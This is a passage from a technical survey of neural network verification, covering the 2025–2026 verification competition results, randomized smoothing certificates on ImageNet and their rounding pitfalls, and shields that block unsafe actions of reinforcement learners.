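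VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters, yet α,β-CROWN solved all 18 of its cases in both years. Some of those cases change a single pixel, while others change every pixel. Changing one pixel affects only a small part of the first layer, because each unit there reads a 3-by-3 patch, while changing every pixel affects the whole layer. The cases therefore vary widely in difficulty even though the network is the same.

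The number of unstable ReLUs is a better guide to difficulty. A ReLU is unstable if its input could be positive at some points in the permitted set and negative at others. Only unstable ReLUs need a relaxation or a split. If x in the worked example ran from 0.1 to 1, both ReLUs would always be active, and the first linear bound would be exact. A smaller set of inputs generally leaves fewer unstable ReLUs. This helps explain why α,β-CROWN solved 99 of 100 cases in a benchmark on camera motion, with networks of up to 7.4 million parameters. In that benchmark, the camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by angles such as 0.00025 degrees.

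The ReluSplitter benchmark isolates this effect. Its program rewrites an existing network so that stable ReLUs become unstable while the network still computes the same function. The property also stays the same but becomes harder to prove. α,β-CROWN left 22% of these cases unsolved in 2025, though it solved all of a different, smaller selection in 2026.

A network's architecture and number of inputs also affect how hard it is to verify. A transformer multiplies values that all depend on the input and passes them through functions more complicated than a ReLU. Each of these operations needs its own relaxation, which loosens the bounds. The number of inputs matters because a tool can split the input range directly when there are two or five inputs, but not when there are 3,072. This is partly why the lattice networks are easy, even though some have 67 million parameters. But a network with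 few inputs can still be hard to verify. PyRAT solved only 8 of 80 cases on a control-certificate benchmark whose network has six inputs and 275 parameters.

These results show that verification works for particular combinations of network, input set and specification, not for all networks with up to 138 million parameters. The transformers in the competition are all far smaller than those in commercial use, which can have billions of parameters.

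### Training networks that are easier to verify

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify. Certified training computes bounds on the network's outputs for a whole set of altered images, often using simple intervals, and adds a penalty if the bounds allow a wrong label. This favours weights that keep the bounds tight, but these weights usually make the network less accurate on unaltered images.

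For a new benchmark in 2026, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six networks with a method called MTL-IBP. It combines the interval penalty with a penalty for errors on images that an attack has altered. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues give these figures for CIFAR-10:

| Permitted change per colour value | Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
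|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| 8/255 | Standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

Ordinary networks exceed 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Certified training thus lowers accuracy by roughly 10 percentage points at a perturbation size of 2/255 and by nearly 40 at 8/255, where the tool can still certify only about a third of images.

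The first two rows don't show which network is more robust, because certified accuracy counts every timeout as a failure. The wide network's certified accuracy is almost six points lower, but if all the images that timed out were in fact robust, it would rise to 74.6% and the narrower network's to 72.6%.

Timeouts also take a lot of computing time. Across the six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 cases ran for the full 1,000 seconds without an answer, or almost 35 days of computing if run one at a time. Kaulen built the competition benchmark from 60 of the 60,000 cases and deliberately included 18 that had timed out, so the 36.7% unsolved share in the earlier table applies to a selection of hard cases.

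### When a "proof" is wrong

In 2026, three tools gave faulty answers on ACAS Xu, meaning answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Across the whole main track, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one. Agate, the early prototype, gave 955, which its developer attributes partly to a last-minute bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, gave 94, and α,β-CROWN gave one. Vibecheck, which finished second, gave none. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, so AI-written code did at least as well on this measure as code that specialists had developed for years.

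An absence of recorded errors is weak evidence, however, because the competition can detect a false proof only if some tool finds a counterexample. On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT answered "proved" in all 200 cases, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, and received the full 2,000 points. A learned verifier that always answered "safe" would have received the same score. ACT may have been right, but it gave ten faulty answers on other benchmarks, and the designers of the vision transformer benchmark had removed most images for which an attack could find a counterexample.

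The α,β-CROWN team designed SoundnessBench to test whether verifiers claim false proofs. It consists of artificial cases with planted counterexamples that standard attacks rarely find. In 2025, all 50 cases had a counterexample, so any claimed proof was false. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples. NeuralSAT claimed 12 proofs and CORA claimed 18, yet the official scoring gave both tools credit for these false proofs.

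The reason was that the official scoring accepted a counterexample only if it violated the specification exactly, with no numerical tolerance, when the organisers replayed it. When Kaulen and colleagues rescored the competition with a tolerance of one millionth, all 30 claimed proofs counted as errors. Across the main track, the number of faulty answers rose from 62 to 495.

Most of the increase came from SobolBox, which samples a network's inputs and searches near the highest and lowest outputs. Its developer describes its "proved" verdicts as high-confidence but unsound. On the sentence-classification benchmark, it received credit for 795 proofs under the exact rule, but 382 of them counted as errors under the tolerance. According to α,β-CROWN's results, the benchmark has 433 true properties and 647 false ones, so SobolBox accepted about 95% of the true properties and at least 59% of the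 false ones. SobolBox is not a learned verifier, but its results show that confidence based on sampled behaviour can be badly wrong when violations are hard to find.

### Rounding and the deployed network

Rounding can also produce a false proof even when the method is correct. In the worked example, the claim "y is always less than 0.5" is false, because y equals 0.5 at x = 0. But a tool that computed the upper bound as 0.4999999 would report that it had proved the claim. α,β-CROWN computes its bounds in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic, both of which round.

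In 2026 the organisers made the checks on counterexamples stricter. A counterexample's input must now satisfy the specification's input constraints exactly, and the organisers run the network in one fixed software environment. If the output misses a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but the counterexample does not count against a tool that claimed a proof.

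Contradictory answers can therefore both earn points. On a cruise-control benchmark with 50 cases, α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each received credit for 17 counterexamples. Because 34 and 17 add up to 51, the organisers must have credited opposite answers in at least one case. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that no such rule can settle cases this close to the boundary for every implementation.

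The same difficulty affects deployment, because a product may run the network on hardware that neither the tool nor the organisers used. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a specification on one machine but not on another, and Szász and colleagues showed that an attacker can build a network to exploit such differences.

Sometimes the verified network is also a simplified version of the one people use. The object-detection benchmark replaces the main part of the YOLOv2 detector with a much smaller network. A database benchmark uses one large network in place of a tree of smaller ones, because the step that chooses between them is awkward to verify. These are reasonable choices for a competition, but a proof about the simplified network does not apply to the original.

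### Making proofs more trustworthy

A tool can protect its own calculation from rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. This makes the bounds slightly looser but keeps them valid. PyRAT's developers say it is sound under floating-point arithmetic when it runs on a CPU. They don't say the same for GPUs, and they entered PyRAT in the 2026 competition on a GPU machine. A tool that handles its own rounding perfectly may still analyse an idealised network that doesn't round, so its developers must also account for how the deployed network rounds.

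Developers can catch some bugs by testing. ACT, for example, runs the network on sampled inputs and checks that each internal value lies within its computed bounds. A value outside them indicates an error, but the check can miss errors, and it did not stop ACT from giving faulty answers.

A stronger safeguard is for the tool to write out a proof that a separate program can check. For the worked example, the proof has one part for each side of the split. Let r₁ and r₂ be the outputs of the two ReLUs, so that y = r₁ − 2r₂. For x ≤ 0, the proof combines three facts:

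- r₁ ≤ 0.5x + 0.5, with weight 1
- r₂ ≥ 0, with weight 2
- x ≤ 0, with weight 0.5

Adding them with these weights gives y ≤ 0.5. The last weight is the value of β that the search found, so the tool has already done much of the work of finding a proof. For x ≥ 0, the facts are r₁ = x + 0.5, r₂ = x and x ≥ 0, which also give y ≤ 0.5. The checker confirms that both sums are correct, that the lines bound the ReLUs, and that the two parts cover every permitted x.

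Gokavarapu proposes a verifier that would store such weights as fractions, so that the checker can use exact arithmetic, and would join the certificates from all the parts into one proof for the whole input set. The paper proves that this design is sound but only outlines the experiments that would measure the computing resources it needs. Large networks could need a lot, because the proof must include a certificate for every part that the search leaves after splitting. The checker would catch a bug or a rounding error in the search, whether people or an AI wrote the search program, but not a difference between the network in the proof and the one in use.

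## ImageNet: randomized smoothing and its certified radius

Researchers use ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, to test image classifiers at a realistic size. The usual input has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. The verification competition includes one network with inputs of this size, VGG-16, but only in 18 selected cases. Randomized smoothing can certify ordinary ImageNet photographs because it needs only the network's outputs on noisy copies of a picture. According to Cohen and colleagues, in 2019 it was the only certified defence that had worked on full-resolution ImageNet.

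The certificates measure a change to an image by its length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, with each value scaled from 0 to 1. A change of length 1 could alter one value by the full 255 brightness steps, 100 values by about 25 steps each, or 1,000 values by about 8 steps each.

### From a vote to a radius

Let f be the base classifier and x an image. Add independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every value in x, and run f on the result. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f is most likely to give:

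g(x) = the label c that maximises P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

Suppose there are only two labels, A and B, and f returns A with probability p > 1/2. An attacker who changes x by a distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy images by r. We know nothing about f except p, so we have to assume the f for which this move lowers the probability of A the most.

In the original cloud, the images that f labels B have a total probability of 1 − p. The worst f puts them where the move raises their probability the most. At a point that lies a distance t from x in the direction of the attacker's change, the new density divided by the old one is exp((rt − r²/2)/σ²). This ratio depends only on t and grows with it, so the most damaging choice is to label everything beyond some value of t as B. The worst base classifier is therefore a linear one, with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's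 change. (The argument is a version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests.)

The rest of the problem has one dimension. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. For A to have probability p, the boundary must be at t = σΦ⁻¹(p). After a move of length r, the probability of A is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

This stays above 1/2 as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), so the certified radius is

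R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

For example, if σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is 1.16. After a change of length 1, the worst base classifier would still return A 63% of the time.

The argument also shows that the bound is tight, because the linear classifier is one possible base classifier with that value of p, and its smoothed version changes its answer just beyond R. So no method that uses only p and σ can certify a larger radius. A real network isn't linear, so its smoothed version may well be robust beyond R, but proving this would require more information about the network.

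With more than two labels, let p_A be the probability of the winner and p_B that of the runner-up. The formula becomes

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

At σ = 0.5, a top class with probability 60% and a runner-up with 10% give a certified radius of 0.38. The two-class formula treats the remaining 40% as a single class and gives a radius of only 0.13.

Later work found a second proof. The quantity Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance (its Lipschitz constant). For the answer to change, A must lose its majority, which means Φ⁻¹(p) must fall to 0. That takes a distance of at least σΦ⁻¹(p).

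For a fixed p, both formulas give a larger radius as σ increases. But more noise also hides more of the image, which lowers p, so the choice of σ trades accuracy against radius.

### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it with a procedure called CERTIFY:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most frequent label as the candidate.
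2. Run f on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often the candidate appears.
3. From this count, compute a lower limit for p that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
4. If the limit is above 1/2, return the candidate and the radius that the limit implies. Otherwise abstain.

The second step needs new copies because a label may have won the first batch partly by luck, and reusing that batch would then overestimate the label's probability. CERTIFY uses the two-class formula, which is simpler and safe because it assigns the runner-up all the remaining probability.

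Suppose σ is 0.5 and all 100,000 copies get the same label. p could still be less than 1, but if it were below 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, the chance of a unanimous result would be less than 0.1%. Using 0.99993 as the lower limit on p gives a radius of about 1.9. If 99% of the copies agree, the lower limit is about 0.989 and the radius is about 1.1.

At this noise level and sample size, no image can get a radius above 1.9, however robust the classifier is. This maximum rises slowly with the number of samples, from about 1.2 with 1,000 samples to about 1.6 with 10,000. A radius of 2.0 would require about 218,000 samples, all assigned the same class.

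*LipNeXt* (2026), which certifies billion-parameter networks with deterministic bounds instead, objects that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is too high for security-critical uses, and that lowering it takes many more samples. Whether 0.1% is too high depends on the use. At that rate per image, a system that certified a million images could issue up to about a thousand false certificates. But with a unanimous vote, lowering the error chance to one in a million takes only twice as many samples for the same radius. Without extra samples, that lower error chance would reduce the radius only from 1.91 to 1.82. The error chance can never reach zero, though, so an application that needs an absolute guarantee needs another method.

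### Certifying and predicting

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds on one graphics processor to certify one ImageNet picture, with a ResNet-50 network as the base classifier. Predicting a label without a radius is much faster. Their procedure for this, PREDICT, runs the classifier on fewer noisy copies of the picture and returns the most common label if its lead over the runner-up is too large to be due to chance. Otherwise it abstains. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, and 65% of the predictions on ImageNet were correct.

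PREDICT abstains more often when it uses fewer copies. With the permitted error at 0.1%, it abstained on 12% of the images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can also cause abstentions. A change slightly shorter than R can't make B the true winner, but it can bring the vote so close to a tie that PREDICT usually gives no answer. The certificate therefore protects against a wrong label but doesn't ensure that PREDICT will answer. To address this, Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the winner keeps a clear lead.

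### From 49% to 74%

Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues added noise to their training images. On 500 ImageNet test images, their best model for a radius of 0.5 had a certified accuracy of 49% and an accuracy of 67% on unaltered images. By 2022, better training methods had raised certified accuracy at this radius to 57%.

*Denoised Smoothing* (2020) put a denoiser, a network that removes noise, in front of an ordinary classifier. The theorem holds for any base classifier, so it also holds for the denoiser and classifier together. This first version certified only 33% of images at radius 0.5, but it worked with classifiers that had not been trained on noisy images.

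The large gain came from better denoisers. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise of many strengths. They set it to remove noise of strength σ, had it estimate the clean image in a single step, and passed the estimate to a standard classifier. Denoising in many small steps, as is usual, produces better-looking images but made the classifier less accurate. They suggest that the extra steps let the denoiser determine how the image is filled in, which is partly the classifier's job. Without training anything, they reached 71.1% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 on 1,000 test images. At radius 3.0 they reached only 13.1%, compared with 23.4% for the best earlier method.

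Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, looked for the cause of the weakness at large radii. A denoised image equals the original plus σ times the error in the denoising model's estimate of the noise, so when σ is large, it can differ a good deal from the images the classifier was trained on. For each training image, they adjusted the noise to maximize the classifier's error, then trained the classifier on the denoised result. This raised certified accuracy to 74% at radius 0.5 and 29% at radius 3.0.

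| Method | Test images | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 500 | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 1,000 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Same method, smaller classifier, rerun in 2025 | 100 | 62% | 54% | 30% | 13% |
| Same, with the classifier trained on denoised images | 100 | 68% | 59% | 39% | 22% |
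| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 100 | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

The increase from 71.1% to 74% means little by itself. With only 100 test images, the sampling error on the 74% spans roughly 65% to 82%. The base classifiers also differ, with 305 million parameters in 2022 and 87 million in 2025. The last three rows are a fairer comparison because they use the same smaller classifier. In those rows, training on the hardest noise instead of random noise raised certified accuracy by six images out of 100 at radius 0.5, one at 2.0 and seven at 3.0. The method probably helps, but the test is too small to measure by how much.

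Diffusion models also require more computation. Carlini and colleagues report a latency of 1.5 seconds per image in batches of 32. The 10,000 samples behind one certificate would take about four hours if that figure is for each image, or about eight minutes if it is for the whole batch.

On CIFAR-10, whose images have only 3,072 values, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from 43% in 2019 to 65.5% with Carlini and colleagues' method and a fine-tuned classifier.

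### Choosing the noise for each image

No single noise level σ is best for every radius. With σ = 0.5 and 10,000 samples, the certified radius cannot exceed 1.6 for any image. Raising σ to 1.0 doubles that limit, but the classifier misclassifies more images. One possible remedy is to let a trained model choose σ for each image.

Choosing σ based on the input image can invalidate the proof, because an attacker's altered image may get a different σ. The prediction would then come from a different smoothed classifier, which the certificate doesn't cover.

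In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) proved that the certificate still holds if σ is constant near the image. If σ is the same everywhere within a distance R_σ of the image, and the classifier with that σ has a certified radius R_c, then the prediction does not change within the smaller of the two distances. This is because every altered image within that distance gets the same σ, so the ordinary theorem applies. They also wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

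A second round of smoothing gives R_σ. A variance estimator predicts the best σ for each of many noisy copies of the image, and CERTIFY computes a radius for the most common prediction. If the choice of σ is stable within 0.7 and the label within 1.2, the final radius is 0.7. Each certificate gets half of the permitted error, so the total stays at 0.1%. On CIFAR-10, the two stages together took 22.6 seconds per image, about 60% more than ordinary smoothing.

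A poor choice of σ by the variance estimator shortens the radius or causes an abstention, but it doesn't make a false certificate more likely. The results on ImageNet are mixed, however:

| Noise | Unaltered images | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 for every image | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| σ = 1.0 for every image | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
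| Multiscale, an earlier adaptive method | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Dual smoothing, fine-tuned classifier | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

Sun and colleagues report relative gains over Multiscale of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, or 4.8, 7.0 and 2.8 percentage points. A fixed σ of 0.5, without fine-tuning, did better than the new method at all three radii. At radius 2.0, where the fixed setting can certify nothing, the new method certifies some images, but fewer than Multiscale.

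The condition on σ also matters for other results. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) uses noise whose strength varies by pixel and reports 62% on ImageNet at radius 0.5 and 50% at radius 2.0. On CIFAR-10 it reports 70% at radius 1.75, where Sun and colleagues' fine-tuned system certifies 8.8%. A reader should check whether the noise pattern depends on the image before accepting so large a gap, because if it does, the certificate must also account for an attacker who changes the pattern.

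### What the certificate covers

The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier g, so an operator who certifies g but then runs the original model f once per image to save time has no guarantee. Smoothing is also unsuitable where the original model's exact output matters. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026), which extends smoothing to models that predict numbers, gives physics simulations as an example.

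A model that called every picture a cat would get the largest possible radius on every image. Certified accuracy excludes wrong answers, but in deployment nobody knows the correct labels, so a large radius on a new photograph doesn't show that the answer is right. However, if an attacker changed the photograph by less than the radius R, the original would get the same label, because it lies within R of the altered version.

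If a model certifies 74% of test images at radius 0.5, the other 26% include wrong labels, abstentions and correct answers with a smaller certified radius. An attacker may be unable to fool the model on many of those images, but smoothing can't prove it.

The certificate also covers only changes smaller than the certified radius. Rotating a photograph slightly or dimming it can change thousands of pixel values and far exceed that radius, even though a person would hardly notice. *Position* (2025) argues more generally that certified robustness does not yet amount to security.

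### Small changes to every pixel

Researchers who study image attacks most often assume that the attacker can change every value by up to 8/255 of the range from black to white. This is a limit on the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single value. If all 150,528 values change by 8/255, the ℓ2 norm, or ordinary length, of the change is 8/255 × √150,528, or about 12.2. To certify a radius of 12.2 with 100,000 samples, σ would have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white, and no classifier could recognise much through such noise.

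At a radius of 0.5, a perturbation spread evenly over the image changes each value by only a third of a brightness step. Even at the maximum radius of 1.9 for σ = 0.5, each value changes by only 1.25 steps.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) showed in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* why other kinds of noise generally can't do better. Their argument needs only a simple base classifier f, which adds up all d values of the image and chooses a label according to whether the total is above some threshold. Independent noise with standard deviation σ in each value partly cancels, so the noise in the total has a standard deviation of only σ√d. An attacker who adds e to every value moves the total by e × d. The attacker can therefore change the smoothed classifier's label once e is larger than a small multiple of σ/√d, and this limit shrinks as the image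 grows. Other kinds of independent noise don't help much, because a sum of many independent values is close to normally distributed.

In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) worked out how much noise smoothing needs to protect against an ℓ∞ change of a given size. To protect every possible base classifier, the noise variance must grow in proportion to the input dimension d in at least 99% of the pixels. They conclude that the usual recipe, certifying an ℓ2 radius and dividing it by √d, is close to the best smoothing can do.

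*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) gives the broadest result. It covers every scheme that uses only the probabilities of the labels under noise, even if the noise varies between images. If the noise leaves different images distinguishable, the certified ℓ∞ radius is at most of order 1/√d, where d is the input dimension. For the ℓ2 norm (ordinary length) and the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes), the limit doesn't depend on d.

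*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024), which describes a different method under the same name, quotes a bound that is consistent with this, although it seems to contradict it. The bound limits the ordinary radius to less than 5/√d times a typical length of the noise. Normal noise has a length of about σ√d, so the √d cancels and leaves a ceiling of about 5σ. At σ = 0.5, the noise added to an ImageNet picture has a length of about 194, roughly 100 times the maximum certified radius of 1.9.

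Higher resolution also has an advantage, as Cohen and colleagues point out, because detailed images tolerate more noise. Enlarging an image from 56 × 56 to 224 × 224 pixels gives 16 pixels for each original one. Averaging those 16 cuts the noise to a quarter, so σ and the radius can both be four times as large. But √d is also four times as large, so in this ideal case the permitted change per value, and therefore the protection against ℓ∞ attacks, stays the same.

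The comparison with formal verification therefore depends on the threat. On CIFAR-10, changing every value by 2/255 moves the image a distance of at most 0.43, so a certificate at radius 0.5 covers it. Carlini and colleagues' 65.5% is then close to the 66.0% that bound propagation certified for the best network in Kaulen's benchmark, though Kaulen's proofs have no sampling error. At 8/255 the distance is up to 1.74. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) certified 18% of 500 images at radius 1.5 and 11% at 2.0, using equal noise in every pixel, while bound propagation certified 35.5% at 8/255. On ImageNet, none of the competition's tools matches smoothing, but smoothing gives no useful certificates against an 8/255 attack.

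Some methods get around the barrier. Yang and colleagues mention an algorithm that collects more information about the base classifier but is 100 times slower. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) lists two other attempts, which reduce the dimension of the input or sample from a second noise distribution. A different noise does help for some norms. Yang and colleagues used uniform noise against ℓ1 attacks on ImageNet and raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 48% to 55%, and to 60% with better training.

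### Rounding errors

The proof works because noisy copies of two similar images look much alike, so f can't treat them very differently. But it assumes exact real numbers, and in computer arithmetic the last digits of a noisy value can reveal the original value.

Voráček and Hein built a base classifier that exploits floating-point rounding. It takes a single number, subtracts 210/255, adds 210/255 back, and returns 1 if rounding has left the number unchanged. Numbers produced by adding noise to 210/255 almost always pass this test. At σ = 0.5, all 100,000 samples passed, which gives the usual certified radius of 1.9. But noisy copies of 0 passed only 46% of the time, so the smoothed classifier gives a different answer at 0, which is only 0.82 from 210/255 and well inside the certified radius.

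The effect is stronger in images because small clues from many pixels add up. For a two-class version of CIFAR-10, Voráček and Hein built a classifier that standard smoothing certifies as correct at radius 3 on 1,000 test images, although each image has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. A dishonest supplier could use such a model to cheat a certification agency that tests on known images.

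Their repair restricts the noisy image to whole brightness steps. The program draws each rounded value directly from a table of probabilities, computed in advance with high precision, instead of adding noise and then rounding. It uses only random whole numbers, so no trace of the original value remains in the last digits. In the one-number example, the repaired method correctly certifies a radius of only 0.6.

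On ImageNet with 10,000 samples, the repaired method took 8.67 seconds per image when it reused the same noise for every image, compared with 8.65 for the standard method. Drawing new noise for each image raised the time to 129 seconds. Each certificate remains valid when the noise is reused, but one unlucky draw can affect many images. On the ordinary networks in the tests, the two methods certified almost the same share of images. Rounding therefore matters mainly when the model comes from someone with a reason to cheat.

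Smoothing also assumes that f has no memory. A program that gave one label for its first million calls and another afterwards could receive large but meaningless certificates. Checking for this requires some access to the code, even though the theorem treats f as a black box.

Other certificates have similar problems. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) describes attacks that found adversarial examples inside the certified radii of linear models and of a network that a leading verifier had checked. It proposes the same outward rounding that protects bound propagation.

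### Faster certificates in 2026

Much of the work in 2026 aims to avoid the thousands of runs per image. *RRISE* (2026) summarises several methods that use fewer samples, for example by stopping once the estimate has settled or by taking fewer samples for easy images. Stopping early requires special statistical methods, because an ordinary confidence limit isn't valid if the program checks it repeatedly and stops at a favourable moment.

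*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces most of the sampling with a calculation of how the noise would spread through a linear approximation of the network near the image. This made certification nearly ten times faster on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but it adds an assumption, since the original theorem needs no approximation of the network. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports a method that runs 9 to 12 times faster than diffusion-based methods on ImageNet, though those methods still certify more images.

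Two papers replace the sampling with a prediction, which makes their methods similar to a learned verifier. *RRISE* trains a model to estimate the radius. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes "proxy certificates" that need less computation and have a marginal guarantee, which limits errors on average over inputs. Unlike CERTIFY's 0.1% limit, an average limit does not protect against an attacker who searches for inputs on which the prediction is too high.

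A predicted radius could still save time without weakening the certificate. The model could pick out the images likely to reach the required radius and decide before sampling how many noisy copies each one needs. CERTIFY would then run on new noisy copies and issue the certificate, so a bad prediction could not raise the chance of a false certificate above 0.1%.

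## Shields: blocking a reinforcement learner's unsafe actions

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly chooses an action, observes the result and receives a reward. It uses this experience to learn a policy, a way of choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible. Because the agent has to try actions before it knows their effects, it can cause accidents during training. Penalising accidents makes them rarer but does not rule them out.

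A shield can rule out unsafe actions because it checks every action before the agent takes it, however the agent's network works. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) showed how to compute a shield from a safety rule (the specification) and a model of the environment. One of their examples, a hot-water tank, is small enough to work through by hand.

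### The water tank as a game

The tank holds 100 litres, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second. While the inlet valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second. Every second the agent sets the valve to open or closed. Its goal is to save heating energy, and it has to learn how that energy depends on the water level. The safety rule is that the tank must never run dry or overflow, and that each new valve setting must last at least three seconds, to limit wear.

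Alshiekh and colleagues write this rule in linear temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators such as G ("at every moment from now on") and X ("at the next moment"). The part about closing the valve reads:

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)).

In words, if the valve is open now and closed a second later, it must stay closed for the two seconds after that. A program turns the whole rule into an automaton, a small machine that stores only the information needed to check the rule. This one has six states, one for each combination of the valve's position (open or closed) and how long it has been there (one second, two seconds, or three or more).

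The model of the environment rounds the water level down to a whole number of litres, from 0 to 99. This reading stays the same or falls by 1 when the valve is closed, and stays the same or rises by 1 or 2 when the valve is open. A reading of 0 counts as dry. The model does not include probabilities or the heater.

Six valve states and 100 readings make 600 combinations. Adding one state for a broken rule and one for behaviour the model excludes gives 602. The algorithm treats these states as positions in a two-player game. The controller chooses the valve setting, an imaginary opponent chooses any flow the model permits, and the opponent wins if the rule is ever broken.

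The algorithm works backwards from the broken rule. In each pass, it marks a state as dangerous if every valve setting lets the opponent break the rule or reach a state that is already marked. Near the bottom of the tank, this goes as follows:

1. Suppose the reading is 1 and the valve has been closed for one or two seconds. Opening it would break the three-second rule, and keeping it closed may bring the reading to 0. Both of these states are dangerous.
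2. Suppose the reading is 2 and the valve has been closed for one second. It has to stay closed, which may lead to a state marked in the first pass, so this state is dangerous too.
3. Suppose the reading is 3 and the valve has been open for at least three seconds. Closing it may lead to the state marked in the second pass. Leaving it open is safe, because at least as much water flows in as out. The state is therefore not dangerous, but the shield has to forbid closing the valve.

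Near the top, the reading can rise by 2 each second. If the valve opens at 93, the reading can go to 95, 97 and 99, and the valve can still close in time. If it opens at 94, the reading can reach 100. The finished shield therefore forbids closing the valve below 4 and opening it above 93. Only nine of the 600 combinations are dangerous, apart from the states with a reading of 0.

The states left unmarked form the winning region. From each of them, at least one action keeps the tank inside the region whatever the opponent does. A shield that allows exactly these actions therefore always has one to allow, so it can enforce the rule forever.

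Alshiekh and colleagues also proved that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, that action could lead to breaking the rule however the agent behaved afterwards. But the shield can block actions that are harmless in the real tank. When the tank holds 3.5 litres, closing the valve for three seconds would leave at least half a litre, but the shield blocks this because the reading is 3. A finer model would allow more actions but need more states.

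### Offering safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

The 2017 paper describes two places to put a shield. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses. A post-shield checks the action the agent has chosen and replaces it if it is unsafe. If the reading is 95 and the valve has been closed for a while, a pre-shield offers only "closed", while a post-shield changes a choice of "open" to "closed".

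A pre-shield leaves the final decision to the agent, but the learning algorithm has to accept a list of allowed actions that changes at every step. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that several popular algorithms have versions that can do this. A post-shield works with almost any agent, even one that has finished training and has no information about the shield.

Replacing an agent's actions can confuse its learning. Suppose the agent chooses "open", the shield substitutes "closed", and a reward arrives. The agent can credit "closed" with the reward, but it also has to record something for "open", which could be a penalty or the same reward. Recording the same reward gives it no reason to stop choosing unsafe actions, while a penalty usually teaches it to avoid them but doesn't guarantee that it will. Either way, the shield has to stay on after training. Agents can also submit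 a ranked list of actions, and the shield then carries out the highest-ranked safe one.

Some learning algorithms provably converge on the best policy when the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action. The proof still works with a shield if the shield and the environment together form an MDP. This requires two things of a post-shield:

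- It must choose replacements in a fixed way. The choice can be random, but its probabilities can't change over time.
- The agent must be able to observe the shield's state as well as the environment's. An agent that saw only the water level could not tell whether the valve was still locked, so the same action at the same level would seem to have different effects at different times.

Even then, the agent converges to the best policy the shield allows, which may earn less reward than the best safe policy if the model is coarse.

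### Effects on violations, reward and learning speed

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on small simulated tasks. In the version published in 2018, they replaced the Atari game Seaquest with a Pac-Man maze.

| Task | Time to compute the shield | Result with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Robot in a 9 × 9 grid | 2 seconds | No violations, and usually faster learning |
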